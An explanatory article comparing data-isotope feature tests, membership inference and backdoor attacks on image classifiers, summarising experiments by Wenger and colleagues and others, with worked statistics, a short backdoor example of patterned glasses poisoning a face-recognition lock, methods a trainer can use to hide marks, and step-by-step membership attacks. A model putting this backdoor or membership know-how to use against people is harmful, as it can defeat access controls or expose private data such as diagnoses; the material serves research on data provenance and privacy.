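# Feature-level dataset inference, membership inference and backdoor attacks: how they differ

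## What do a feature test, a membership test and a backdoor each do?

Feature-level dataset inference, or a "feature test", uses a trained model to determine whether its training set held any data with a given feature, such as a faint pattern that a photographer blended into some pictures. Membership inference determines whether one specific example was in the training set. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Feature tests and membership inference both aim to find out what the training data contained. When the tester planted the feature, a feature test also resembles a backdoor, because both begin with someone slipping an unusual pattern into the training data.

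A model learns from a collection of examples called the training set. For an image classifier, each example is an image with a label, such as "cat" or a person's name. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Given a new image, the trained classifier returns a probability for every label, and the probabilities add up to 1. A classifier with three labels might return 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for "fox". Its answer is "cat", but the 0.02 is also worth watching because it can rise to 0.05 without changing the answer.

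People who want to know what data a model was trained on usually don't work for the company that made it. They have black-box access, so they can submit images and see the outputs but not the parameters. MIT's lecture notes *Data Privacy and Security* give the example of a cloud image service, where a customer can send any valid image, natural or not, and get back labels with their probabilities. White-box access also includes the parameters.

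### Memorised examples and spurious correlations

If training extracted only general patterns, a model would reveal little about any particular photo. In practice models also memorise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave this a precise meaning. Take a training procedure A, a training set S and the i-th example in it, an image x with label y. Then

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr[\text{model trained on } S \text{ gives } y \text{ for } x] - \Pr[\text{model trained on } S \text{ without example } i \text{ gives } y \text{ for } x]$$

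The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If models from repeated training runs label a photo correctly 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 20% of the time when it isn't, the value is 0.75. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when the value exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5.

Feldman argues that a good training procedure does this because real data has a long tail. Pictures of birds cover many species, angles and settings, so a set of n pictures will include many kinds that occur only once. Some of these kinds make up roughly one in n of all bird pictures, and memorising the single example improves accuracy on later pictures of the same kind. Others are outliers that will never recur, and memorising them doesn't help. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart from one example, so the safe policy is to memorise both. In Feldman's example, there are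 50,000 samples and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then the only one of their kind, and a procedure that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

That is a theoretical model, and memorisation does not always help. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that suppressing memorisation raised accuracy on new images in one setting and lowered it in another. But memorisation does happen, which matters more for tracing training data than whether it is useful. In a network that Becker and colleagues trained normally on a large image collection, the internal representation held enough detail about individual images for one added layer to predict arbitrary labels for about 70% of them.

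A spurious correlation is a link that a model learns between a label and a feature irrelevant to it. In the usual example, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), researchers trained a classifier on 20 photos chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers created this flaw on purpose to test whether people would notice it, so the experiment shows that such flaws can occur but not how often they do. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives a less contrived example, in which a classifier may separate cows from camels by grass and sand, since backgrounds tend to be simple and to fill much of the image. Labels with few examples are especially prone to spurious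 correlations, according to *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), because a handful of pictures often share the same surroundings.

Feldman's argument concerns whole examples, while a pattern blended into a photo is only part of one. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, provided much of the missing evidence about such patterns. They added an artificial pattern to a few training images with the same label, then checked how often adding it to other images raised the probability of that label. With some patterns, one to three altered images among 50,000 or more were enough for a noticeable effect. The datasets were small standard image collections, and the networks generally learned patterns spread over the whole picture more readily than small localised ones.

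The same trace in a model can be used for either a membership test or a feature test. *Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) describes a face-recognition model whose training set included a photo of Tony Blair against a distinctive pink background. The model relied on Blair's face in other photos of him, but on the pink background in this one. Leino and Fredrikson, who had white-box access, treated that reliance as evidence that this exact photo was in the training set, which is membership inference. Yang and colleagues describe the case differently. In their account, the model gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to anyone in front of a pink background, so an outsider could show it other people against pink and infer that the training set contained some photo of Blair with a pink background. This is a feature test, and it doesn't require a copy of the original photo.

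### One user's selfies, three procedures

This section uses an example from *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs*, by Wenger, Li and colleagues, which also draws the distinction between the three techniques. A user called Taylor posts selfies on social media and suspects that a face-recognition company has scraped them to train a model. Taylor controls how the photos look, but the company chooses the labels and presumably files all the photos under one identity. Taylor cannot see the rest of the training set or the model's parameters. Once the model is public, Taylor can query it and, Wenger and colleagues assume, see a probability for every label. If the model returned only a name, Taylor would have much less information to test with.

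For a membership test, Taylor takes one selfie and asks whether the company trained on that photo. Nobody has to alter anything beforehand. The crudest method is to submit the selfie and conclude that it was used if the model names Taylor correctly, but a good model also recognises people in photos that were never in its training set. More careful methods compare the model's output with the outputs of shadow models, which the tester trains to imitate the target on data whose membership is known. That takes extra data and computing power, and Taylor has little of either. A successful test gives evidence about this specific photo. Membership tests can also be used to harm people. In the MIT notes' example, a model is trained only on records of patients with HIV, so anyone who can establish that a person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis.

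For a feature test, Taylor has to blend a mark, such as a faint copy of an unrelated picture, into some of the selfies before posting them. (Wenger and colleagues call a marked example an isotope.) If the company trains a model on these selfies, the model should learn to associate the mark with Taylor's label. Taylor later adds the mark to photos of other people and checks whether it raises the probability of "Taylor" more than an external mark does, which is a similar pattern that Taylor never published. A positive result is evidence that the training set contained images with Taylor's mark and label, but it doesn't show which selfies were used or how many.

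Marking makes the test practical for Taylor, but the definition doesn't require it. The pink background got into the training data without anyone planning it, and a tester can ask about a natural feature in the same way.

A backdoor is used to control a model's answers rather than to find out what is in its training data. Suppose a stranger wants a face-recognition lock to accept them as Taylor. The stranger gets photos of various people into the training set, all wearing the same patterned glasses and all labelled "Taylor". The trained model works normally on ordinary faces, but it answers "Taylor" for anyone in those glasses. The stranger has no need to test whether the photos are in the training data, having put them there. Taylor could not easily do the same with the selfies, because this simple form of the attack depends on choosing the labels.

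| | Feature test | Membership test | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question or aim | Did the training set hold any data with this feature? | Did the training set hold this example? | Make the model misbehave when the trigger appears |
| Who changes the training data | The data owner, by adding a mark; nobody, if the feature is natural | Nobody | The attacker, often including the labels |
| What the tester or attacker must hold | The feature, a comparison feature, some similar images and query access | The example itself and query access; often shadow models too | A way into the training data, and the trigger |
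| What a success establishes | Some data with the feature was in the training set | This example was in the training set | The attacker can switch on the planted behaviour |

### A short passage and an unsettled vocabulary

The three-way distinction rests on one brief passage in the 2024 isotopes paper, which also appears, worded slightly differently, in the 2022 preprint by Wenger, Li and colleagues. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that isotopes, like membership inference, use a model's outputs to infer something about its training data. But isotopes reveal whether the training data included any data with a particular feature, rather than whether it included a specific input. They distinguish isotopes from backdoors by their effect on the model, since a backdoor makes it misclassify, whereas an isotope mark shifts the probability of a low-ranked label without changing the top answer. The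 passage is meant to set a new method apart from related ones and doesn't formally define any of the three.

"Feature-level dataset inference" is a descriptive label for what that passage covers, not an established term. The closest established term is "property existence", which Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022) use in *SNAP* (posted in the same month as the isotopes preprint) for testing whether any training example has a given property. They note that such a test does not require complete knowledge of any particular example. In *Property Existence Inference against Generative Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) frame the test as a choice between two hypotheses, that the share of training examples with the property is zero or that it is above zero. One of their examples, testing whether a given person's images were used to train a model, is very close to Taylor's question.

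Several related terms are easily confused with these. Property inference usually estimates a proportion, such as the share of records from women. Dataset inference, as described in *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues), tests whether a known collection of examples was used in training by pooling weak evidence from each one. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) instead use the term "dataset-level membership inference", and look for evidence in the spurious correlations that a dataset leaves behind. Because the names are a poor guide, it is safer to distinguish methods by what each one is meant to find out.

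### Turning a shift into a verdict

Suppose the average probability of "Taylor" is 0.03 with Taylor's mark and 0.02 with the external mark. The difference might come from the selfies, or it might be noise. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding between these explanations. It starts from a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the tester rejects only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Here, the null hypothesis is that both marks produce the same average probability for the label.

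The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true, which here means that the marks had equal effects. For example, a fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses only about 2% of the time, so getting 15 heads has a p-value of about 0.02. The tester fixes a threshold in advance and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. Wenger and colleagues mostly use 0.1, which is fairly lenient. It takes further argument to get from a p-value to the contents of a training set, and a p-value of 0.02 does not mean that there is a 2% chance that the company is innocent.

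Two rates describe how well a test performs over many models. The true positive rate is how often it returns "used" when the trainer did use the data, and the false positive rate is how often it does so when the trainer did not. If a test flags 90 of 100 models trained on marked selfies and 5 of 100 trained without them, its rates are 90% and 5%. The 10 models it missed are false negatives. Neither rate means much alone, since a test that returned "used" every time would have a true positive rate of 100%. A stricter threshold generally lowers both rates.

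Even when a test has good rates, many of its accusations can be wrong. Suppose Taylor runs this test on 110 services, 10 of which trained on the selfies. Taylor should expect nine correct accusations and five false ones. The test's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right, is therefore about 64%. Leino and Fredrikson give precision particular weight because they hold that confidently identifying even one training example already violates someone's privacy.

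## How can a model reveal that it was trained on images with a given mark?

A model trained on marked photos tends to link the mark to the photos' label. The isotope method of Wenger and colleagues tests for that link by comparing the model's response to the user's mark with its response to an external mark. Their experiments, published between 2022 and 2024, cover only image classifiers.

### Marking and publishing the photos

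Taylor begins by choosing a mark. A good mark looks unlike anything in Taylor's ordinary photos, because a model is unlikely to associate a common feature with one label. It also needs to differ from other people's marks. In the experiments, the best marks were pictures chosen at random from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

Taylor then blends the mark into some of the selfies. For each affected pixel, the new value is

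$$x' = \alpha t + (1-\alpha)x$$

where x is the pixel's value in the selfie, t is the value at the same place in the mark, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how visible the mark is. A mask determines which pixels the formula applies to, and the others keep their old values. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, suppose the selfie has the value 100 at some point and the mark has 200. With α = 0.4, the new value is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140. With α = 0.1 it would be 110, and with α = 1 the mark would cover the selfie completely. Most of the experiments use 0.4, which can leave a visible ghost of the second picture. Wenger and colleagues expect privacy-conscious users to accept this, since many people already post photos with filters on them.

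Taylor can make the marks without using machine learning, and doesn't need to know what kind of model the company will build or which labels it will use.

Next, Taylor posts the marked selfies along with some unmarked ones. The company scrapes them, removes duplicates, adjusts the colours, assigns the labels and trains its model. Trainers also commonly flip, crop and rotate images at random so that the model doesn't depend on exact positions. Wenger and colleagues did this in all their experiments, and the better marks still worked.

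The method works only if the company gives most of the marked photos the same label. Face recognition normally guarantees this, because each person has one label. With other subjects, the user has to guess which photos will share a label, for instance by putting one mark on cat photos and a different one on dog photos.

In the training set, Taylor's mark appears only in photos labelled "Taylor", so it perfectly predicts that label. The model therefore learns to rely on the mark to some extent, alongside Taylor's face.

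### Comparing two marks

Once the model is public, Taylor submits a few ordinary photos to find which label is Taylor's. Taylor also collects a small set of similar photos with other labels, such as pictures of celebrities. The set excludes Taylor's own face because the test measures a rise in the probability of Taylor's label, which should start out low. Wenger and colleagues illustrate the expected effect with a ten-label classifier. Marking pictures whose true label is 0 raises the average probability of label 7 from 0.01 to 0.1, but the classifier still predicts 0.

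Taylor compares the mark with an external mark of the same kind and visibility. If Taylor's mark is an ImageNet picture, the external mark is another ImageNet picture. Comparing marked and unmarked copies of the celebrity photos could produce false alarms, because some overlays raise the probability of a given label even in a model that never trained on them.

Wenger and colleagues call the whole procedure the verifier. With their settings, it works as follows:

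1. Draw 250 photos from the celebrity set.
2. Make two copies of each photo, and blend Taylor's mark into one and the external mark into the other.
3. Submit all 500 images and record the probability of "Taylor" for each.
4. For each photo, subtract the probability under the external mark from the probability under Taylor's mark.
5. Run a paired one-sided t-test on the 250 differences, and count the round as a success if the p-value is below 0.1.
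6. Repeat this for five rounds, and return a positive result if at least 60% of them, or three, succeed.

The test is paired because each photo serves as its own comparison. Some celebrities look more like Taylor than others, which raises the probability under both marks, and the subtraction removes this. It is one-sided because only a rise under Taylor's mark counts as evidence. The test statistic is

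$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences (how much they vary from photo to photo) and n is the number of photos. (This t is unrelated to the t in the blending formula.)

Suppose the average difference is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Taylor couldn't detect a shift that small from one photo, because the variation between photos is much larger. With 250 photos, s/√n is about 0.0063, so t is about 3.16 and the p-value is about 0.0009, far below the threshold. With 25 photos, the same average and standard deviation would give t = 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, and the round would fail.

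Five rounds take 2,500 queries. Wenger and colleagues found that five rounds worked slightly better than one, while ten added little. (Their printed pseudocode has a different final condition, which divides the number of successful rounds by what is elsewhere the number of labels. No model in the experiments could meet that condition, so it is presumably a misprint. The steps above follow their prose.)

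### How visible and how common the mark must be

Wenger and colleagues ran most of their tests on four image collections: GTSRB (43 types of traffic sign), CIFAR100 (100 classes of everyday object), PubFig (65 people) and FaceScrub (530 people). They averaged each result over five runs with different marked labels. They measured the false positive rate by swapping the two marks and counting how often the external mark raised the label's probability significantly more than the true mark did.

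In a preprint, Wenger and colleagues tested four types of mark on CIFAR100. Two blacked out pixels, either in a square or scattered at random. The other two blended in a picture, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a random ImageNet photo. They tested each type at 36 combinations of α, the mark's visibility, and p, the share of the label's images that carried the mark. The square's true positive rate never exceeded 0.4, and the scattered pixels' rate was zero in all but one combination. Hello Kitty reached 0.75 once, but its rate had no steady pattern and was often zero at higher visibility. Only the ImageNet photos were consistently detectable, with a rate of 1.0 in most combinations where α was at least 0.4.

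This is consistent with the finding by Yang and colleagues that a model can pick up a pattern from as few as one to three images, because the two experiments set different standards. Yang and colleagues checked whether a pattern raised the label's probability at all. Wenger and colleagues say that their three weaker marks could also raise it, but not by enough to stand out from an external mark of the same type. They conclude that a mark should have rich and unusual features. A photograph has many more of these than a black square.

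For PubFig, the preprint gives true positive rates for ImageNet marks when 20 of the 65 people had marked photos:

| Share marked (p) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 0% | 12% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 0% | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
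| 50% | 0% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mark's visibility (α) matters more here than the share of a person's photos that carry it (p). Marking half of the photos at α = 0.2 failed, while marking 1% of them at α = 0.6 worked every time. A faint mark is weak in both the training photos and the test photos, because the verifier blends it into the test photos at the same strength. FaceScrub needed somewhat more marking, with α at least 0.4 and p at least 15%.

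The method suits face recognition because one person can make the share p large. Taylor probably supplies every photo under the label "Taylor", so marking 10% of the selfies gives p = 10%. If Taylor instead posts 100 marked cat photos and a company trains on a million cat photos, p is only 0.01%. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study cases where many users contribute to one class and p falls below 10%.

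With α = 0.4, p = 25% and one marked label, the verifier had a true positive rate of 1.0 and a false positive rate of 0 on CIFAR100, PubFig and FaceScrub. On the traffic signs, the false positive rate was 0.4. Wenger and colleagues suggest that the simple network they used for this task may have memorised less, but they did not test this.

Chen and Pattabiraman (2024) later reproduced the main result independently in *Anonymity Unveiled*, running the original code on CIFAR100 with 50 marked classes. They found a bug that put the true and external marks on different sets of photos, which undermines the pairing. After fixing it, they still got a true positive rate of 99.63% and a false positive rate of zero, so the bug does not explain the method's success. However, they object to the swapped-marks definition of a false positive. When they compared pairs of marks that the model had never trained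 on, the verifier gave a positive result about 36% of the time.

When Wenger and colleagues marked up to half of the classes, overall accuracy changed by less than 1%. But accuracy on an individual class fell once 60% or more of its images had the mark, because the model then treated the mark as a core feature of the class and did worse on unmarked images.

### Many users and larger models

If isotopes became popular, a training set would contain many people's marks. Wenger and colleagues simulated this by giving different marks to 5% to 50% of the labels, with α = 0.4 and p = 10%. The true positive rate was at least 0.99 on CIFAR100, 0.85 on FaceScrub and 0.72 on the traffic signs. On PubFig it was at least 0.98, except when 10% of the labels had marks, where it fell to 0.64. In their text, they give 0.98 as the minimum for PubFig and don't mention this exception.

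It is harder to check that each mark raises the probability of only its own label. Taylor can't do this alone because she doesn't know other people's marks, so Wenger and colleagues imagine a third party who knows them all. This test succeeded for at least 95% of the pairs of marks on CIFAR100 but only 70–75% on FaceScrub. On the traffic signs, it succeeded for 20% when 5% of the labels had marks and for about 70% in most other settings.

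Several users can also share a label, as when many people post cat photos. With up to six marks in one CIFAR100 class, each on 5% of the images, the true positive rate stayed between 0.8 and 1.0, and the false positive rate was at most 0.12. The verifier can't tell these marks apart because they all raise the probability of the same label. When one user's marked photos ended up under several labels, detection was almost perfect for up to five labels and fell to about 0.8 for ten.

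The largest experiment used a model trained on ImageNet with 1,000 labels. With marks on up to 100 labels, the average true positive rate was 0.96 and the false positive rate was 0.02. The test that ties each mark to its own label succeeded 99% of the time, much more often than on FaceScrub.

In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) provide some evidence from a newer type of network. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet after blending patterns of random pixels into 0.1% of the training images at a strength of 0.2. When they showed the model the bare patterns, the associated label was among its top ten predictions for 55% of them, compared with 1% expected by chance. This experiment was a baseline for their own method. It did not replicate the isotope verifier, which puts the mark on other photos and measures small shifts in probability. But it shows that blended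 patterns can leave a trace in a modern network despite heavy random alteration of the training images.

Wenger and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on their own training code. They uploaded marked CIFAR100 data to Google's Vertex AI, which trains a model without disclosing its design or how it processes the images. With one marked class, the true positive rate was 1.0 and the false positive rate was zero. With 20 marked classes, the rates were 0.89 and 0.07. Isotopes can therefore remain detectable after commercial training whose details the user can't see, although here the researchers supplied the whole dataset.

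Many companies retrain the last few layers of an existing network instead of training one from scratch. This could remove the effect of a mark if the model recognises the mark's features in earlier layers. On FaceScrub, with 25 marked labels, isotopes were still detectable when the researchers retrained at least three layers. Retraining three layers also gave the most accurate model, so a trainer would have little reason to retrain fewer.

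Taylor's scenario assumes a classifier with a label for each person, but commercial face recognition systems often turn each face into a list of numbers and look for the closest matches in a database of reference photos. Wenger and colleagues tested Amazon's Rekognition, which works this way. When they submitted a marked photo that was already in the database, Rekognition returned it as the top match. When they submitted new photos with the same mark, it often returned marked reference photos too, with the first in about fifth place on average. Wenger and colleagues point out that this check doesn't strictly require isotopes, since submitting the original photo is enough. The check also covers only the reference database, so it can't show which photos trained the underlying network.

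### Sunglasses and bandanas as marks

Taylor can't edit footage from a surveillance camera, but could wear something distinctive in front of it. Wenger and colleagues tested this idea with photos of ten people, some of whom wore sunglasses, a bandana, stick-on dots, white tape or a tattoo. They added these photos to FaceScrub, then chose one person at a time as the user and one object as that user's mark. The mark appeared in a quarter of the user's photos, or between 5 and 11 of them. The other four objects served as external marks. No two photos were identical apart from the object, so the researchers had to use an unpaired t-test, which is less sensitive when photos vary a lot.

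| Object | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Dots | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| White tape | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Tattoo | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Bandana | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers got even these results only by raising the p-value threshold from 0.1 to 0.4. At that threshold, an object with no effect would still succeed in a single round 40% of the time, and in three or more of five independent rounds about 32% of the time. The results for dots and tape are not far above that. The bandana failed completely, because the other objects always raised the person's label more than the bandana did, even though only the bandana was in that person's training photos. Wenger and colleagues conclude that large, distinctive objects worn on the face work best, but only the sunglasses gave convincing results. The researchers also trained just five models for each object.

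### Comparison with radioactive data

The closest earlier method is radioactive data, which marks a dataset by shifting its images in a chosen direction in a network's internal features. Wenger and colleagues compared it with isotopes on CIFAR100. With white-box access, radioactive data failed when 1% of the dataset was marked but succeeded at 5%, 10% and 20%. In what they call the black-box setting, where they prepared the marks with one type of network and tested a model of another type, it failed at every level, with p-values between 0.33 and 0.82. Isotopes succeeded at every level with query access alone, with p-values of at most 0.00002.

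The percentages measure different things. For radioactive data, 5% is the share of the whole dataset that is marked. For isotopes, it is the share of labels that include marked images, and only a tenth of the images under each of those labels were marked, so isotopes succeeded with about 0.5% of the dataset marked. However, radioactive data is meant for the owner of an entire dataset, who can choose which images to alter across every label, while isotopes are meant for someone in Taylor's position. The comparison shows that radioactive data would be of little use to Taylor, but not that isotopes would serve a dataset owner better. Wenger and colleagues also caution that isotopes don't always succeed at the lowest level of marking.

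### What a trainer can do to hide the marks

A company that wants to conceal its use of scraped photos could try to find and delete the marked ones. Wenger and colleagues tried a tool that highlights the parts of an image a model relies on. It did not flag the marks when α was at most 0.4 and p at most 20%, and it showed only slight signs of them at higher settings. A search for unusual images in the training set found marked images only by flagging many unmarked ones too, so the company would have to inspect the flagged images by hand or discard a lot of good data. Two backdoor detectors also missed most of the marked images.

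Someone training a model can also leave the marked photos in and try either to stop the model from learning the marks or to hide what it has learned. Wenger and colleagues tested several such methods on CIFAR100 models with 25 marked classes, α = 0.4 and p = 10%.

Adding random noise to the training images lowered the model's accuracy faster than it lowered the verifier's true positive rate. So did adding noise to the model's raw output scores before it converted them to probabilities. A company that tried to hide the marks with noise would therefore make its model less accurate before it succeeded in hiding them.

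**Adding more marks.** This was the one measure that worked. The researchers blended pictures of traffic signs into every training image, since a company wouldn't know which photos users had marked. Once these extra marks had a visibility of 0.2 or more, the verifier's true positive rate fell to zero. The likely reason is that a blended picture is no longer a distinctive clue when every image has one. At a visibility of 0.2, the model lost at least 5% of its accuracy. (One figure caption in the paper states that accuracy suffered more than detection, but the main text clearly describes detection collapsing.)

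Wenger and colleagues argue that this loss may be unacceptable to a trainer, but a company facing a lawsuit over scraped photos might well prefer a slightly worse model. They also suggest that users could respond with different kinds of marks. That would be difficult, because three of the four kinds they tested were unreliable even when nobody was trying to defeat them.

**Restricting the outputs.** The verifier normally needs a probability for every label, but a service could return only a ranked list of its top guesses. Wenger and colleagues adapted the test to use ranks. If a service returns five labels and "Taylor" is not among them, the test ranks it sixth. So if "Taylor" ranks fourth under Taylor's mark and drops off the list under the external mark, the difference is two places. The true positive rate stayed high in tests with lists of 2 to 50 labels. Telling different users' marks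 apart became much harder, but that matters only to a third party who knows several marks.

CIFAR100 has only 100 labels, however, so even a low-ranked label has a fair chance of making the list. In a face recognition model with millions of people, "Taylor" might never appear among the top five for photos of someone else, whichever mark they had. Wenger and colleagues did not test models of that size, but they did check what real services returned at the time. Most returned every label above a confidence threshold that the customer could lower, while the face recognition service Face++ returned at most five matches.

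Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. To try to make the model forget the marks, the researchers gave faces from FaceScrub the labels of the marked CIFAR100 classes and trained the model on them. The model forgot how to recognise the original objects much faster than it forgot the marks.

This test was drastic because the new images were unrelated to their labels. Companies more often update a model with similar images, such as new photos of the same people. These would reinforce the model's recognition of Taylor's face but not the link between the mark and the label. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that long periods of such retraining could erase the effect of isotopes on a model, and they leave this for future work. They also did not test differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence a model. They thought it reduced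 accuracy too much at the time for companies to use it when training ImageNet or face recognition models.

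## Why is "any data with this feature" a different question from "this example"?

A feature test and a membership test can give opposite answers about the same model and both be right. A company may have trained on one of Taylor's marked selfies but not on the particular selfie that Taylor asks about. Researchers make such questions precise by describing them as guessing games, a method borrowed from cryptography. A challenger makes a secret random choice while training a model, and an adversary examines the model and tries to guess the choice. ("Adversary" is the standard term, even when the guesser is someone like Taylor with a legitimate complaint.)

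### The membership game and the feature game

The basic membership game comes from Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of such games, give an equivalent version:

1. The challenger draws n − 1 examples at random from some source, such as all the photos on a website.
2. The challenger draws two more examples, z₀ and z₁, from the same source.
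3. The challenger secretly flips a fair coin, and adds z₀ to the training set on heads or z₁ on tails.
4. The challenger trains a model on the resulting n examples.
5. The adversary receives the model and z₀, and guesses how the coin landed.

The adversary also knows the source, the training method and the size of the training set. In the basic game the adversary can inspect the model's parameters, while a black-box version allows only queries. The usual score is the adversary's advantage:

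$$\text{advantage} = 2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1 = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

Blind guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. A test with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% is right 92.5% of the time in this game, so its advantage is 0.85.

The challenger draws z₀ and z₁ from the same source so that an adversary can learn nothing about the coin from z₀ alone. Some researchers instead require a non-member to be absent from the training set, but Salem and colleagues show that this can let an adversary gain an advantage without looking at the model. If one popular picture makes up half of the source, a large training set almost certainly includes it, so an adversary who sees that picture can guess "member". This strategy alone gives an advantage of nearly 0.5.

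The following game for a feature was adapted for this comparison, not taken from the literature. It needs a feature, such as Taylor's mark, and a number k.

1. The challenger draws n − k examples that lack the feature.
2. The challenger draws k examples that have the feature and another k that lack it.
3. The challenger secretly flips a fair coin, and adds the k examples with the feature on heads or the other k on tails.
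4. The challenger trains a model on the resulting n examples.
5. The adversary receives the model and a description of the feature, but none of the k examples, and guesses how the coin landed.

The adversary now has a pattern instead of a photo, and the coin flip controls k examples instead of one. The challenger keeps the feature out of the first n − k examples because otherwise it could also be present on tails, and the flip would no longer determine whether the dataset contains the feature. Taylor has the original selfies but doesn't know which of them the company collected, and the isotope test doesn't use them.

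Several published games resemble this one. Salem and colleagues describe one in which the adversary has all of a user's records, and another in which the adversary knows only what kind of data the user produces. The second is close to the feature game, though they class it with property inference because the adversary must determine which of two sources the training data came from. *Range Membership Inference Attacks* (Tao and Shokri, 2024) asks whether the training set held any example within a given range, such as all photos of one person. In that game the coin selects the range that the adversary receives, whereas in the feature game it changes the training set.

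Chaudhari and colleagues call property existence a generalisation of membership inference, and the feature game shows why. If only one possible photo has the feature, and k is 1, then asking whether any photo with the feature was in the training set is the same as asking whether that photo was. The two questions differ when several different examples can share the feature.

### Different selfies with the same mark

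Suppose Taylor posts three selfies. The beach and birthday selfies have the mark, and the café selfie doesn't. Four companies train models, and each uses at most one of the three.

| Taylor's data in the training set | Any photo with the mark? | The beach selfie? | The café selfie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A: the beach selfie | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company B: the birthday selfie | Yes | No | No |
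| Company C: the café selfie | No | No | Yes |
| Company D: none | No | No | No |

Companies A and B have no photo of Taylor in common, but the feature question has the same answer for both. The membership question about the beach selfie has different answers, because only one of them has that photo. Company C used Taylor's data but no marked data, so a feature test on its model should come back negative.

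If z₁, z₂, …, zₘ are all the examples that have the mark, the relation between the questions is

$$\text{mark present} \iff z_1 \text{ was used, or } z_2 \text{ was used, or } \dots \text{ or } z_m \text{ was used}$$

Proof that a company used the marked beach selfie also proves that its training set held the mark. But proof that the training set held the mark doesn't prove that the company used the selfie, unless it is the only marked photo, because the mark could have come from any of the m photos. If the mark was absent, the company used none of the marked photos, although it may have used unmarked ones. Showing that the company didn't use the beach selfie doesn't prove that the mark was absent, because Taylor would still have to rule out every other marked photo.

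These relations hold between facts about the training set, but a test can get those facts wrong. In the PubFig experiments, the isotope test missed faint marks even when half of a person's photos had them, so a negative result doesn't rule out the marked photos. Taylor also can't safely answer the feature question by running a membership test on every marked selfie and looking for a single positive. With 100 selfies and a 1% false positive rate for each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 63% if the errors are independent. Even at 0.1% per selfie, it is nearly 10%. Tao and Shokri considered a similar shortcut for ranges, taking the highest membership score among sampled points, and concluded that it is inadequate.

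Membership also applies only to the exact training example, so a correct membership test should give a negative answer for a mirror image of a training photo. Tao and Shokri found that mirroring a picture could cut its membership score from high to zero in a classifier that had not trained on mirrored copies. Overall, mirroring lowered the attack's AUC by 20%. (The AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.) A different photo of the same person is also a non-member, even if it reveals the same private facts.

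Testing a range instead of a point improved results on image data by about 5% in the hardest setting Tao and Shokri tried. The gain is modest, but they sampled at most 15 points per range.

### How membership attacks work

A membership attack needs some sign that the model's output on an example differs because the model trained on it. The simplest sign is the loss, which measures how poorly the output fits the correct label. If the model gives that label probability p, the usual loss is −log p. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so Yeom and colleagues guess "member" whenever the loss is below a threshold.

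Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this attack on a classifier for CIFAR10, a ten-label dataset similar to CIFAR100. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. This is because any decent model gives an easy image a low loss, whether or not it trained on that image. The 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members, so a high loss was much more informative.

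Carlini and colleagues conclude that average accuracy is a poor measure of an attack. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

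Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack, uses shadow models to allow for how easy each example is. To test one photo, the attacker

1. trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half with the photo and half without it;
2. records the probability p that each shadow model gives the photo's correct label, and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve;
3. fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the photo and another to the models that didn't;
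4. queries the target model with the photo and converts its probability in the same way;
5. divides the height of the "trained" curve at that value by the height of the "not trained" curve, and guesses "member" if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

Suppose shadow models typically give the beach selfie's label a probability of 0.98 if they trained on it and 0.73 if they didn't. On the converted scale these are about 4 and 1. Suppose also that both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the company's model gives 0.97, or about 3.5, the ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence that the selfie was in the training set.

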